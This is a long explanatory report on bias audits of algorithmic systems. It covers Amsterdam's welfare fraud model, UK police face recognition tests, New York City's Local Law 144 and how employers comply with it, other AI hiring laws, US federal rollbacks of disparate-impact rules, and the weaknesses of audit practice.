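Lighthouse Reports explains part of the failure. More than half of the training cases had merited investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7 per cent of people, so the model's cut-off was probably too low for ordinary applicants. Raising it could have reduced the number of investigations. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, and some of it could be chance. Suppose 800 men and 800 women applied, and the model wrongly flagged women at a rate 22 per cent higher than men. The z-score for that difference would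 be only 1.4 if the men's rate were 10 per cent, but 2.8, which chance would rarely produce, if it were 30 per cent.

Staff asked for about another year to improve the model. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot instead. He later said he would have found it hard to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

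Stopping Smart Check was reasonable, because the model was no better than the caseworkers at finding faulty applications and might have been less fair. But the city went back to caseworkers whose bias it had measured but not corrected. It promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but postponed it several times. Loek Berkers, a former Smart Check data scientist, complained that returning to the old process was also a decision, and one that kept its biases.

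### Britain's welfare department

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions tests the model it uses to flag possible fraud in requests for welfare advances. In February 2024 an internal fairness analysis found statistically significant differences in how the model selected people of different ages and nationalities, among other groups. The public learned of this only in December 2024, when The Guardian reported on documents that the Public Law Project, a legal charity, had obtained through a freedom-of-information request. The department had not yet tested for bias by race or sex. It saw no immediate cause for concern, partly because a member of staff makes the final decision. The doctors in the American health study barely corrected their model's errors, so this defence is weak without evidence that the department's staff do.

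### Face recognition in UK police searches

British police run about 25,000 searches a month on the Police National Database, comparing a photograph of an unknown person, often from CCTV, with some 19 million custody images. The Home Office commissioned the National Physical Laboratory to test the facial recognition software independently, and the government published the results, *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), in December 2025.

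The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers and a database of about 180,000 custody images, with equal numbers from six groups defined by ethnicity and sex. When a volunteer was in the database, the software ranked the right image first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. The differences between groups appeared when the volunteer was not in the database, so the right answer was "no match". The software gives each comparison a similarity score, and the police can set a threshold below which it returns nothing. The table shows, in per cent, how often the software returned at least one wrong person, and how often it found the right one at the strictest threshold.

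| Person in the photograph | False match, threshold 0.7 | False match, threshold 0.8 | Correct match, threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White man | 8.4 | 0.0 | 90.5 |
| White woman | 14.9 | 0.1 | 92.1 |
| Asian man | 38.6 | 5.3 | 99.0 |
| Asian woman | 48.0 | 3.0 | 96.9 |
| Black man | 26.8 | 0.4 | 83.0 |
| Black woman | 71.6 | 9.9 | 90.1 |

At a threshold of 0.8, a search for a Black woman was almost 100 times as likely to return a wrong person as a search for a white woman. At 0.9 there were no false matches, but the software missed 8 per cent of the people who were in the database. The rates for individual groups are imprecise, since only 60 volunteers were Black women, but the main differences are too large to be due to chance.

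A false match can make someone in the database a suspect. Most false matches are of the same sex and ethnicity as the person in the photograph, so who is falsely matched also depends on whom the police search for. The laboratory recalculated its results at a threshold of 0.7 as if the people searched for had the same demographic mix as those arrested. On that basis, Black women would be about 1 per cent of the people searched for but 9 per cent of the top false matches, while white men would be 69 per cent of the people searched for and 29 per cent of the top false matches. The figures for real searches will differ because the real database is not evenly balanced between groups. Real images are also often worse than the clear photographs in the test.

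### How the police and the government responded

The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) says that the software was more likely to wrongly return people from some groups "in a limited set of circumstances", and that it found the right person in over 99 per cent of searches at the setting the police used. In the laboratory's test, the software reached that rate only at thresholds of about 0.8 or lower, where false matches differed greatly between groups. The police therefore probably used a setting at which the bias matters.

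The police had known about the problem for over a year. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the laboratory's findings reached police chiefs in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias, but reversed the order the following month because forces complained about getting fewer leads. The share of searches that returned a possible match had fallen from 56 to 14 per cent.

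That fall does not show how many useful leads the police lost. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.85 cut false matches from 2.7 to 0.2 per cent of searches, while correct matches fell only from 99.0 to 97.4 per cent. The police may have lost more correct matches than the laboratory did because their images were worse, or many of the leads they lost may have been false. They could have checked a sample of old searches to find out before reversing the order.

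The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it had first heard about the bias the previous week, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police. The APCC, which represents elected police and crime commissioners, concluded that forces had used the technology without adequate safeguards.

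The Home Office said it had bought a new algorithm that could run without significant differences between groups. In the meantime, it relied on trained staff to check every match and asked the police inspectorate to examine how forces used the system. The tested software dates from 2020, and its maker has updated it several times since, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*.

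The inspectorate's report of November 2026 casts doubt on the human checks. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) reports that some investigators did not know they had to look for other evidence before acting on a match. In a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on the results. The inspectors also found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. As of November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, but nobody knows how many people they had questioned by mistake. In November 2026, the government announced new laws and an independent watchdog for police face recognition (Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026)).

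### What different auditors brought to light

Organisations often knew about the bias before the public did. Rotterdam, Amsterdam, the UK welfare department and the police all had internal or commissioned test results before journalists reported on them. These organisations also had the outcome data that an auditor needs to calculate error rates, and Amsterdam used its access to test its caseworkers. France's social security agency, however, told Lighthouse Reports that it had never audited its fraud model for bias.

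Official auditors could examine systems that would otherwise have stayed closed to scrutiny, but their findings depended on what they checked. The Dutch Court of Audit looked mainly at safeguards. The National Physical Laboratory measured the face recognition software precisely but did not examine how officers used the results. The inspectorate later found that how officers used them was a separate problem.

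Journalists had less data but more freedom to choose their questions. They tested Smart Check for bias against parents, which the city had not done, and revealed that British police had dropped a measure that reduced bias. Obermeyer and colleagues were also independent, but a hospital that used the software gave them its records, so they could trace the bias to its cause. Barcelona's employment service gave Galdón-Clavell similar access.

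The most worrying failures came after tests had shown Amsterdam and the British police that their systems treated groups differently. Amsterdam's official, who had to defend the pilot before the city council, stopped it, but the police chiefs lowered their threshold again without telling the regulator or the public.

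## Do laws that require bias audits work?

Amsterdam and the British police could decide whether to test their systems and when to publish the results, but a law can take that choice away. New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, was the first law to require independent bias audits of commercial software. Several research teams and the state's auditors have since examined how it works in practice.

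### What Local Law 144 requires

The law covers employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to hire or promote people for jobs in the city. An independent auditor must have tested the tool within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool. Candidates cannot insist on a human reviewer instead unless another law gives them that right, for example because of a disability.

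A tool counts only if it uses machine learning, statistical modelling or a similar method to produce a simple output, such as a score or a ranking. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, added a further condition about how the employer uses that output. The employer must do at least one of the following:

- rely on the output alone
- give the output more weight than any other criterion
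- use the output to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgement.

Two employers with identical software can have different duties under the law. It applies to an employer that interviews the 20 candidates with the highest scores, but not to one that gives equal weight to the score, the résumé and a phone call, even if the score harms the same group at both. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) notes that a points score with weights set by hand also falls outside the law's definition, even if the person who set the weights chose them in order to discriminate.

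Lobbying helped make the definition this narrow. Groves and colleagues read the 46 public comments on the final draft of the rules. Vendors and hiring platforms called the law too broad, and one platform wanted companies to use an internal team instead of an independent auditor. Campaign groups asked the city to drop the words "substantially assist", which introduce the condition about how employers use the output. They argued that employers could use this wording to exempt themselves, but the city kept it.

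The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race and by combinations of the two, but not by age or disability. For a tool that selects candidates, these ratios compare selection rates. For a tool that scores them, they compare the share of each group that scored above the median for everyone. The median can conceal the gap that matters to applicants. Suppose a tool scores 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and the employer interviews the 200 people with the highest scores:

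| | Men | Women | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored above the median | 520 (52%) | 480 (48%) | 0.92 |
| Interviewed | 130 (13%) | 70 (7%) | 0.54 |

If the auditor treats this as a scoring tool, the employer publishes the 0.92 and has complied with the law.

The employer would also comply if it published the 0.54 ratio. Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio, so it does not require an employer with a very low ratio to fix the tool or stop using it. The city's lawmakers relied on publicity instead. They expected that candidates would learn which employers used biased tools and could avoid those employers, and that employers would demand better tools from vendors. Other discrimination laws still apply, so a low published ratio could help a rejected candidate in court.

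### How many employers published an audit?

*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) tested whether job seekers could find employers' bias audits. In autumn 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, and only 11 employers had published both. Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit. The sample came mostly from employers that had hired Cornell University graduates, so the results may not apply to shops and warehouses.

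The students clicked through an average of 17 pages looking for a notice and 19 looking for an audit. Employers put the documents in website footers, FAQs or long pages of legal disclaimers. One employer published an audit but argued in the preface that the law did not cover its software.

The 95 per cent of employers with no audit on their websites did not necessarily all break the law. An employer may not use such a tool, may have decided that its tool is out of scope, or may be ignoring the law, and an outsider cannot tell which. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". When they wrote to the employers, 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. One company said that it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City.

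A longer search found more audits but not many more employers. By November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues had collected 116 audits from 44 reports posted by 31 organisations. These covered about 2 per cent of Fortune 500 companies, although an industry report found that more than 98 per cent of those companies use software to track applicants. Much of that software may fall outside the law, so the difference does not show how many companies are evading it.

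An employer with a bad audit result has good reasons not to publish it. The penalty is between $500 and $1,500 a day for each violation, and Wright and colleagues calculate that the top rate adds up to $547,500 a year. If the chance of a penalty were one in a hundred, the expected cost of a full year's violation would be about $5,500. Publishing an impact ratio of 0.6 could lead to a far more expensive lawsuit, and no federal rule protects employers who publish such figures to comply with a city law. The expected penalty would be higher if the city counted every affected applicant as a separate violation, but the law does not make clear whether it can.

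### What do the published audits contain?

Wright and colleagues found 386 impact ratios in 13 different audit reports, and more than 95 per cent were above 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues found that 53 per cent of their audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. The two findings are more compatible than they look, because an audit can contain dozens of ratios. If an audit had 25 independent ratios, each with a 3 per cent chance of being below 0.8, the chance of at least one low ratio would be

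1 − 0.97²⁵ ≈ 0.53

Real ratios are not independent, but the example shows why the share of audits with at least one low ratio can be much larger than the share of all ratios that are low.

Neither percentage measures how often hiring tools discriminate. All the low ratios involved race, either alone or combined with sex. In 41 per cent of the sets of results with a low ratio, the tool favoured a white group over a non-white one. The rest had no clear pattern, and some may be due to chance in small groups. The high ratios are no more reliable, since employers with poor results could decide that their tools were out of scope. Most audits also left out applicants whose race or sex was unknown, which can change a ratio considerably.

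Auditors did not agree on how to calculate an impact ratio. The law requires them to compare each group's rate with that of the group with the highest rate, so no ratio should be above 1, but 54 per cent of the audits had at least one ratio above 1. This was usually because the auditor had excluded some groups when choosing the comparison group. Suppose a tool selects 60 per cent of a small group, 50 per cent of white applicants and 45 per cent of Black applicants. The impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.75 if the auditor includes the small group and 0.90 if the auditor excludes it.

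Employers may use "test data" instead of real applicants' records when they have too few records for a statistically significant audit, and 16 per cent of the reports did so. One auditor produced the scores with a random number generator instead of the tool. Random scores put about half of every group above the median, so the impact ratios will be close to 1 whatever the tool does. In another report, every group had exactly the same selection rate. Test data can be useful if the auditor runs invented applications through the tool, as in a paired test.

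Most reports used real records, but auditors may combine records from several employers and kinds of job. The pymetrics study found that pooling records can hide disparities in particular jobs. An employer may rely on an audit that contains little or none of its own data, and readers usually cannot tell. Reports on HireVue's tools posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington appeared to contain results from the same calculations. Gerchick and colleagues could not identify the job in 62 per cent of the audits. In 86 per cent, they could not find the date the employer began using the tool, although the law requires employers to disclose that date.

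Companies advertised their audit results despite these problems. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", but the public version of the audit did not report how many applicants were in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" although demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

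### What auditors say about the law

Groves and colleagues interviewed 17 experts and practitioners between July 2023 and January 2024, including people who carried out the audits. Most approved of the law's aims but did not think it created an effective system.

Interviewees' most common problem was access to data. The law puts duties on employers, but the vendor often holds the records an auditor needs and doesn't have to hand them over. One interviewee, who described the vendor as the only adversary in the process, had to be "kind of aggressive" to get the data. Others said non-disclosure agreements between vendors and employers made the data harder to get.

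Auditors also have great freedom in choosing which records to test. The same interviewee said an auditor acting in bad faith could easily pick rows that "would give stellar results". The city forbids auditors to infer applicants' race or sex, but interviewees said some still inferred them from names. One client had no data on sex and assumed that half of its applicants were women. If a company assigned sex to its applicants at random, the selection rates for "men" and "women" would be roughly equal even if the tool rejected every real woman.

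The interviewees disagreed about what makes an auditor independent. The law requires the auditor to have no financial stake in the outcome, but some employers took this to mean that another department of the same company could do the audit. Many auditors tested existing clients' tools, and several also sold those clients advice. One argued that working closely with clients improved their data and therefore the audit. Others refused to give advice or avoided calling themselves auditors.

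The interviewees also described some benefits. Clients who had never considered bias began to document their systems, and some who had withheld data gave full access once the first results suggested a problem. One interviewee compared the law to the first pancake, which turns out badly but makes the later ones better. Because auditors profit from laws like this one, their criticisms of it are more persuasive than their support for the idea.

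### How has the city enforced the law?

By early 2025, Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action by the city. The New York State Comptroller audited the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the department's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance reviews. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's team reviewed 32 companies and found 17 potential violations, where the department had found one.

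These were only potential violations, and 32 companies are too few to show how many of the city's employers break the law. But the comparison reflects badly on the department's checks, which missed most of the likely violations at the companies it reviewed. Checks this weak will not deter many other employers.

The department agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The consultancy tells employers to expect stronger enforcement, and it would benefit if they believed this, because it conducted the audits in a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected. In *Local Law No. 25* (2026), the New York City Council has since ordered a study of how algorithmic tools and automated employment decision tools affect employees.

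Better checks would solve only part of the problem. Wright and colleagues say that enforcement depends on complaints and that the law gives the department no power to investigate proactively or demand records. To complain, an applicant would have to know that the employer used a tool, that the tool influenced the decision enough for the law to cover it, and that the employer had not published an audit. Few applicants can know that a tool was used, and almost none can know how much it influenced the decision.

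### Has the law reduced discrimination?

Nobody knows whether Local Law 144 has made hiring fairer. The simplest test would be to follow the same tools from year to year, but Gerchick and colleagues found matching 2024 reports for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some of the 2024 reports appeared to reuse data from the same period as the 2023 ones. Others replaced the earlier report at the same web address, so the old figures disappeared. Even if the published ratios did improve, the reason could be that employers with bad results had stopped publishing them.

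The law has made some information public for the first time and created a market for auditors, but it has not led to the informed choices lawmakers hoped for. A job seeker who finds a low impact ratio still does not know whether a human recruiter would have been fairer, because no law requires employers to publish data on their recruiters' bias.

Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central public archive, a standard format and audits that cover more groups. Groves and colleagues want future laws to hold the developers of the tools accountable as well. These changes would help, but they would not reveal which employers had wrongly exempted themselves. A city could address this by requiring every large employer to declare whether it uses software to score or rank candidates, and to explain any exemption it claims. An inspector could then check whether the declaration was true.

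### What do other laws require?

Few other places have copied New York's requirement for an annual outside audit. Most laws require organisations to assess their own systems, or forbid discriminatory results without specifying how to measure them.

| Law | Main duty related to bias | Outside audit | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Publish impact ratios every year | Yes | July 2023 |
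| EU AI Act | Examine training data for bias and manage the risks | Not usually for hiring or credit | December 2027 |
| Illinois Human Rights Act | Tell workers about AI and avoid discriminatory use | No | January 2026 |
| California employment regulations | No required test, but testing counts in a dispute | No | October 2025 |
| Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024 | Take reasonable care and assess impact every year | No | Postponed in 2025 to June 2026 |
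| Canada's federal directive | Assess impact and test for bias before launch | Peer review for riskier systems | 2019 |

The EU's AI Act avoids New York's biggest mistake by putting most duties on a system's provider, who controls its training data and design. In the version adopted in 2024, providers of high-risk systems must examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, keep technical records and make human oversight possible. For hiring and credit systems, the provider can usually check its own compliance. Public bodies that use high-risk systems, and companies that use them to evaluate people's credit, must also assess their effect on fundamental rights before first use.

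The act does not tell providers which fairness measure to use or how large a disparity is acceptable. But providers can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover for a breach, which is more than employers in New York face. The EU has postponed these duties, so there is no evidence yet of how well they work.

Illinois's amended Human Rights Act prohibits discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and, since 1 January 2026, has required employers to tell people when they use it (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). The Act does not require anyone to measure disparities, so an employer could break the law without knowing, and an applicant would struggle to prove it. New York requires employers to measure disparities but allows any result. A law that combined New York's measurement requirement with Illinois's prohibition would be stronger than either.

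California's employment regulations give careful employers a reason to audit for bias, though they do not require any employer to do so. In a discrimination case, the employer can cite its efforts to test for bias in its defense, and the other side can use a lack of testing against it. Employers must also keep data from automated decision systems for four years.

Colorado's 2024 law was the most ambitious in the United States. As passed, it covered important decisions in lending, housing, health care and other areas as well as employment, and imposed duties on both developers and deployers. Legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026, and the Justice Department has backed xAI's lawsuit against it. A separate Colorado law on bias in insurance has been in force since November 2023, but Groves and colleagues note that it does not require independent audits. Connecticut also has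 a broad AI law, SB5, which National Law Review (2026) lists among the new rules employers must follow.

Canada's directive on automated decision-making applies to federal agencies, not to private employers or banks. Before an agency launches an automated decision system, it has to complete a questionnaire that places the system at one of four levels of impact, and publish the result. Agencies must also test their data for unintended bias. At the higher levels, outside experts have to review the system and a person has to make the final decision. The published results give the public a list of systems to examine, which New York does not have, but the agency that wants to use the system answers the questionnaire itself.

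### The US federal retreat

American bias audits matter partly because a large disparity can lead to a discrimination case. The federal government has been trying to remove that possibility since April 2025, when President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a lower priority and to end disparate-impact liability wherever they could.

The Justice Department followed in December 2025 with a rule for organisations that receive federal money, including state and local agencies. According to National Law Review's *Justice Department Erases Disparate Impact Liability from Title VI Enforcement Regulations* (2025), these organisations no longer face liability for disparate impact under the department's Title VI regulations, which cover race, colour and national origin, but intentional discrimination remains illegal. The rule affects public services as well as employers, because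 a welfare or police department now faces less risk of federal action if its software unintentionally harms one racial group more than others.

The next target was the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, the 1978 document that contains the four-fifths rule. It explained how an employer could measure adverse impact and defend a test that caused it, for example with evidence that people who score higher do the job better. On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department advised the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission that its guidelines on disparate impact were unconstitutional, according to ASE's *What's New at the EEOC*. The department accused the commission of pressuring employers to make race-based decisions, according to CBS News' *DOJ finds EEOC violated civil rights laws with guidelines that pressured employers*.

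On 8 December 2026 the commission voted 2–1 to rescind the selection standards in the guidelines, including the four-fifths rule. It also voted 2–1 that day to end the annual reports in which large companies state the race, ethnicity and sex of their workers. Companies with at least 100 employees and federal contractors with at least 50 had filed these reports since 1966, with figures for ten broad job categories (Greene, 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*).

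### What remains of the law?

The commission has withdrawn its guidance, but employers can still be liable for disparate impact, as TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule* confirms. The Supreme Court recognised disparate-impact claims in employment in 1971, Congress wrote them into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act in 1991, and only Congress or the courts can remove them. Rejected applicants can still bring cases like *Mobley v. Workday*. Their lawyers can use impact ratios and significance tests, but the employer can answer that the commission no longer endorses the 0.8 threshold.

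Rejected applicants will probably get less help from the government. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's enforcement plan up to 2029 gives priority to disparate treatment (intentional discrimination) and moves attention away from disparate impact, according to Arnall Golden Gregory's *What Employers Need to Know About the EEOC’s Rescission*. A vendor that trains a model on past decisions rarely intends to discriminate, so claims about biased AI will usually depend on disparate impact. Private lawyers can take some of these cases, but only if they can find out about the disparity and afford to prove it.

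The guidelines may also remain partly in use at other agencies. The commission said in its plans for the change that rescinding them would not affect how other agencies interpret and apply them, National Law Review reports. A separate proposal would no longer require employers to keep the evidence that justifies a selection test. Employers would still have to keep ordinary personnel records for a year, and longer if somebody brings a charge, according to Reed Smith's *What's new in U.S. employment reporting requirements*. A year of records is often too little to study a small group, so an auditor may need to pool several years.

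States can also keep their own rules. California requires companies with 100 or more employees, including at least one in the state, to report pay and hours by race and sex. Barnes & Thornburg's *EEOC Votes to Scrap 60-Year-Old Workforce Demographic Reporting Requirements* says this requirement continues whatever the EEOC does.

### Who is right about the federal changes?

Andrea Lucas, who chairs the commission, argues that the workforce reports raise serious constitutional problems and encourage discrimination against people who are not considered minorities. In NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026), Lucas says many companies published their figures after the murder of George Floyd in 2020 and then began to consider race and sex in hiring and promotion. Some paid managers to meet diversity targets. Lucas adds the commission can still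 subpoena demographic data when it investigates an employer.

The commission's only Democrat, Kalpana Kotagal, replied: "Erasing data won't erase discrimination. It will make it harder to prove." Karla Gilbride, the commission's general counsel under President Biden, said that investigators used the reports to decide which employers to focus on. Kotagal had argued in July that employers also need workforce data to check themselves and to comply with new state laws, according to the law firm Seyfarth.

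Investigators can subpoena an employer once they suspect it, but that power is a weak substitute for the reports, which helped them decide which employers to suspect.

The reports were never very informative for audits of AI, however, because they count a company's employees and not its applicants. If 5 per cent of a company's engineers are Black, the cause could be a biased screening tool, a lack of Black applicants or decisions made decades ago. An auditor needs selection rates, which no federal report contained. The loss of the guidelines is probably more serious for auditors, because the guidelines gave employers, vendors and courts a shared method.

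Critics of the four-fifths rule have some evidence that a number meant as a warning sign became a target. Nine of the people Groves and colleagues interviewed said that auditors had to deal with the 0.8 threshold to satisfy their clients, even though New York's law does not mention it. An employer could reach the threshold by favouring applicants because of their race, which is the Justice Department's objection. But it could also do so by dropping an irrelevant requirement or choosing a better model, and the guidelines allowed it to keep a test with a low ratio if the test was justified. The risk of misuse is a stronger argument for clearer guidance about lawful remedies than for having no guidance, since employers can still be sued over disparate impact.

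The end of the workforce reports could also lead to a dispute over New York City's rules. Under those rules, auditors must use the race and sex categories that employers are "required" to report to the federal commission. Once that duty ends, an employer could argue that the rules no longer name any categories. A court might well still apply the old list, but the city could prevent the dispute by writing the categories into its rules.

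## How far can an audit's result be trusted?

An employer in New York can publish a favourable audit of a biased tool even if every auditor is honest and every calculation is correct. Suppose 300 of 1,000 hiring tools treat some group much worse than others, and each auditor passes 95 per cent of the sound tools and, by mistake, 20 per cent of the biased ones. After one audit each, 665 sound tools and 60 biased ones have passed, so a tool that passed has about an 8 per cent chance of being biased, compared with 30 per cent before the audit.

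Suppose a company whose tool fails an audit can hire another auditor, up to a total of three, and publish only the favourable report. If the auditors' mistakes are independent, nearly all the sound tools eventually pass, but so do 146 biased ones. The chance that a tool with a favourable audit is biased doubles to 17 per cent. Someone who reads only the published report cannot know how many auditors the company hired.

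### Who chooses and pays the auditor?

Accountants call this opinion shopping. The companies in the example get lucky, but a real company can look for an auditor known to be lenient. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* adds that auditors who adopt stricter independence rules than the law requires risk losing clients to other auditors.

The company can also control what the auditor examines and what the public reads. According to Birhane and colleagues, HireVue commissioned ORCAA's audit and defined its scope. HireVue then put the final report behind a non-disclosure agreement, and critics accused it of misrepresenting the results, according to *Who Audits the Auditors?* HireVue did say it would stop analysing applicants' faces, but only after a privacy group complained to the Federal Trade Commission.

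Companies pay their financial auditors too, but under rules that bias auditing mostly lacks:

| | Financial audit | Bias audit |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Formal training and accreditation | Some courses, but mostly learning on the job |
| Standards | Widely accepted | Several competing sets of criteria |
| Result | One of four defined opinions | Usually no agreed categories |
| Selling other services to the same client | Restricted in the US since 2002 | Common |
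| Oversight | Regulators and professional bodies | Little so far |

One of the four opinions a financial auditor can issue is a "disclaimer", in which the auditor declines to give an opinion and explains why. A bias auditor who lacks race data for most applicants could use a similar category. Without it, the auditor may publish ratios for the few applicants whose race is known and leave readers to notice that the rest are missing.

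Even these rules do not guarantee honest accounts. Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of the energy company Enron before it collapsed in 2001, and EY approved those of the German payments company Wirecard for years before it went bankrupt in 2020. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compared audit systems in finance, environmental protection and health, and concluded that audits alone are unlikely to make companies accountable for their algorithms.

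Still, a company can pay for an audit without compromising it if the contract protects the auditor. The contract for the later pymetrics study, for example, gave the company no veto over the findings. Readers can judge an audit better if they know the terms of the contract as well as who paid.

### What the audit leaves out

A narrow scope can make a correct result misleading. In Barcelona, Galdón-Clavell's funding conditions restricted the audit to bias and fairness, so it did not measure possible problems with privacy and governance. Galdón-Clavell disclosed this restriction, but a company may not disclose that its audit covered only the software and not the recruiters.

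Most bias audits also do not test whether the system works. A tool that ranked applicants at random would pass most of these audits but be useless to the employer. Galdón-Clavell cites a 2020 review of 18 vendors of pre-employment tests, which found that the vendors differed widely in how they validated their tests. An auditor should at least ask for evidence that people with higher scores do the job better, because without it even a small disparity between groups is hard to justify.

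Ragnedda and Ruiu object more broadly to what they call "bias laundering". Officials make a political choice about what to predict, engineers turn it into a technical target, and an auditor checks the model against that target. The audit then makes the choice look authoritative to the public, although nobody has examined it. They want auditors to record who defined the problem, who controls the data and the model, who benefits, who is harmed by its errors, and who can contest a decision. For instance, a welfare model might save inspectors' time by making claimants spend days collecting documents, which a table of error rates would not show.

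One objection to broad audits is that auditors have no mandate to decide whether a city should investigate welfare claimants at all. Another is that such audits tend to be vague. Birhane and colleagues found that audits had more effect when they named a specific system and made specific demands, and critics thought ORCAA's review of HireVue was too general to support such demands. But most of Ragnedda and Ruiu's questions are factual, such as whether a claimant can reach an official with the power to correct a mistake. Auditors can answer these and leave the policy decision to the city council.

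*Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, which examines audits of software for interpreting DNA evidence, argues that a poorly designed standard can lend credibility to audits that arguably comply with it but do not achieve what the standard's creators intended. Local Law 144 had a similar weakness.

### Choosing the measure after seeing the results

In 2018, IBM reported that its face-analysis software had an error rate of 3.5 per cent on darker-skinned women. Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, measured 17 per cent. IBM had counted only results with a confidence of at least 99 per cent, whereas the researchers counted every face the software labelled. Both figures could be correct, but IBM's left out the faces that were hardest for the software to classify.

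A company that calculates many figures can usually find a favourable one. If a biased system has a one in ten chance of passing on any particular combination of measure, cut-off and time period, it has an 88 per cent chance of passing on at least one of 20 independent combinations. Real combinations overlap, so the true chance would be lower, but still far above one in ten. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026), which presents a more efficient way to test language models for bias, warns that companies might audit only the measures on which they do well. An auditor interviewed by Groves and colleagues complained that New York's method makes this easier. Traditionally, the auditor picks the protected group before looking at the data, but under the city's rules the comparison depends on which group has the highest rate.

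The best remedy is for the auditor to file a dated plan with a regulator or a public archive before receiving any results. The plan should list the measures, groups, cut-offs and records. Because the data often contain surprises, the auditor can add further tests later, provided that the report labels them as additions. The auditor should also write the plan. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which concerns the safety of the most advanced AI models, recommends that auditors define the measures themselves instead of validating the company's choices.

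### Checking what the company hands over

A company could also make its system behave differently for auditors than for the public. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) notes that a company under outside pressure can benefit just from appearing fair. Auditors therefore need evidence from real decisions.

An auditor can check for false records by drawing a random sample from the full log of decisions and asking those applicants what they submitted and what answer they got. If 5 per cent of the log entries are false, a sample of 60 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). The sample cannot reveal applicants who are missing from the log, so the auditor should also compare the log's total with another count, such as the number of confirmation emails sent.

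The auditor needs the right to see the log. Groves and colleagues note that some regulators in the Netherlands and Australia have legal powers to audit algorithms. Most other outsiders need the company's permission. *Audit Cards* (2025) reports interviews with ten experts on AI evaluation, who said that companies give third-party auditors access to proprietary models voluntarily. A company that can withdraw access has some influence over what the auditor writes.

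An auditor can check a secret model using a cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof, in which one party convinces another that a calculation has a certain result without revealing the data behind it. *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (2024) applies this method to bias. The company first "commits" to a model and a test data set, which is like sealing them in an envelope so that nobody can alter them later. It then proves that the gap between groups in that model's results on that data set is within a limit. The auditor learns nothing about the model's parameters or training data.

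These proofs used to be impractical for large models. *FairZK* (2025) produced one for a model with 47 million parameters in 343 seconds. It saved time by calculating fairness from the model's parameters and summary information about the inputs, without running the model on a particular data set.

A proof of this kind guards against a false calculation and a switched model if the company also proves that its real decisions come from the model it committed to. It cannot show that the test data resemble real applicants, that the recorded outcomes are true or that the measure is the right one. It also doesn't cover a recruiter who ignores the scores. For most hiring and lending audits, access to real records is probably more valuable than such a proof.

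### What surveys of auditors have found

*Who Audits the Auditors?* identified 438 people and 189 organisations involved in AI auditing or related work. The researchers interviewed ten leaders in the field and received 152 survey responses, 56 of them from people who had taken part in an audit. Only 7 per cent of the auditors used a standardised framework and set of tools. When the researchers asked 43 auditors for a link to their work, seven supplied some documentation and four supplied results.

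Getting companies to act was a bigger problem than measuring bias. Of 43 auditors surveyed, 65 per cent lacked a commitment from the audited company to fix problems within a set time, and 53 per cent lacked the power to require changes before launch. Four in five had recommended changes that companies did not make, although the survey did not measure what share of all recommendations companies ignored.

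The survey also casts doubt on the common argument that paid auditors get better access. No internal auditors said they lacked the data or technical access they needed, but 58 per cent of hired outsiders and 50 per cent of independent auditors did. Each of the last two groups had at most 16 people, so the difference between them means little, but there is no sign that hired outsiders had better access than independent auditors. Most respondents were American, and people who answer a survey about auditing may not be typical auditors.

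Birhane and colleagues reviewed 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022, along with audits by journalists, campaign groups, governments, law firms, consultancies and companies. Only some audits led to consequences for the organisations responsible. Among academic audits of particular products, models or algorithms, 32.5 per cent of abstracts mentioned bias but only 14 per cent mentioned accountability.

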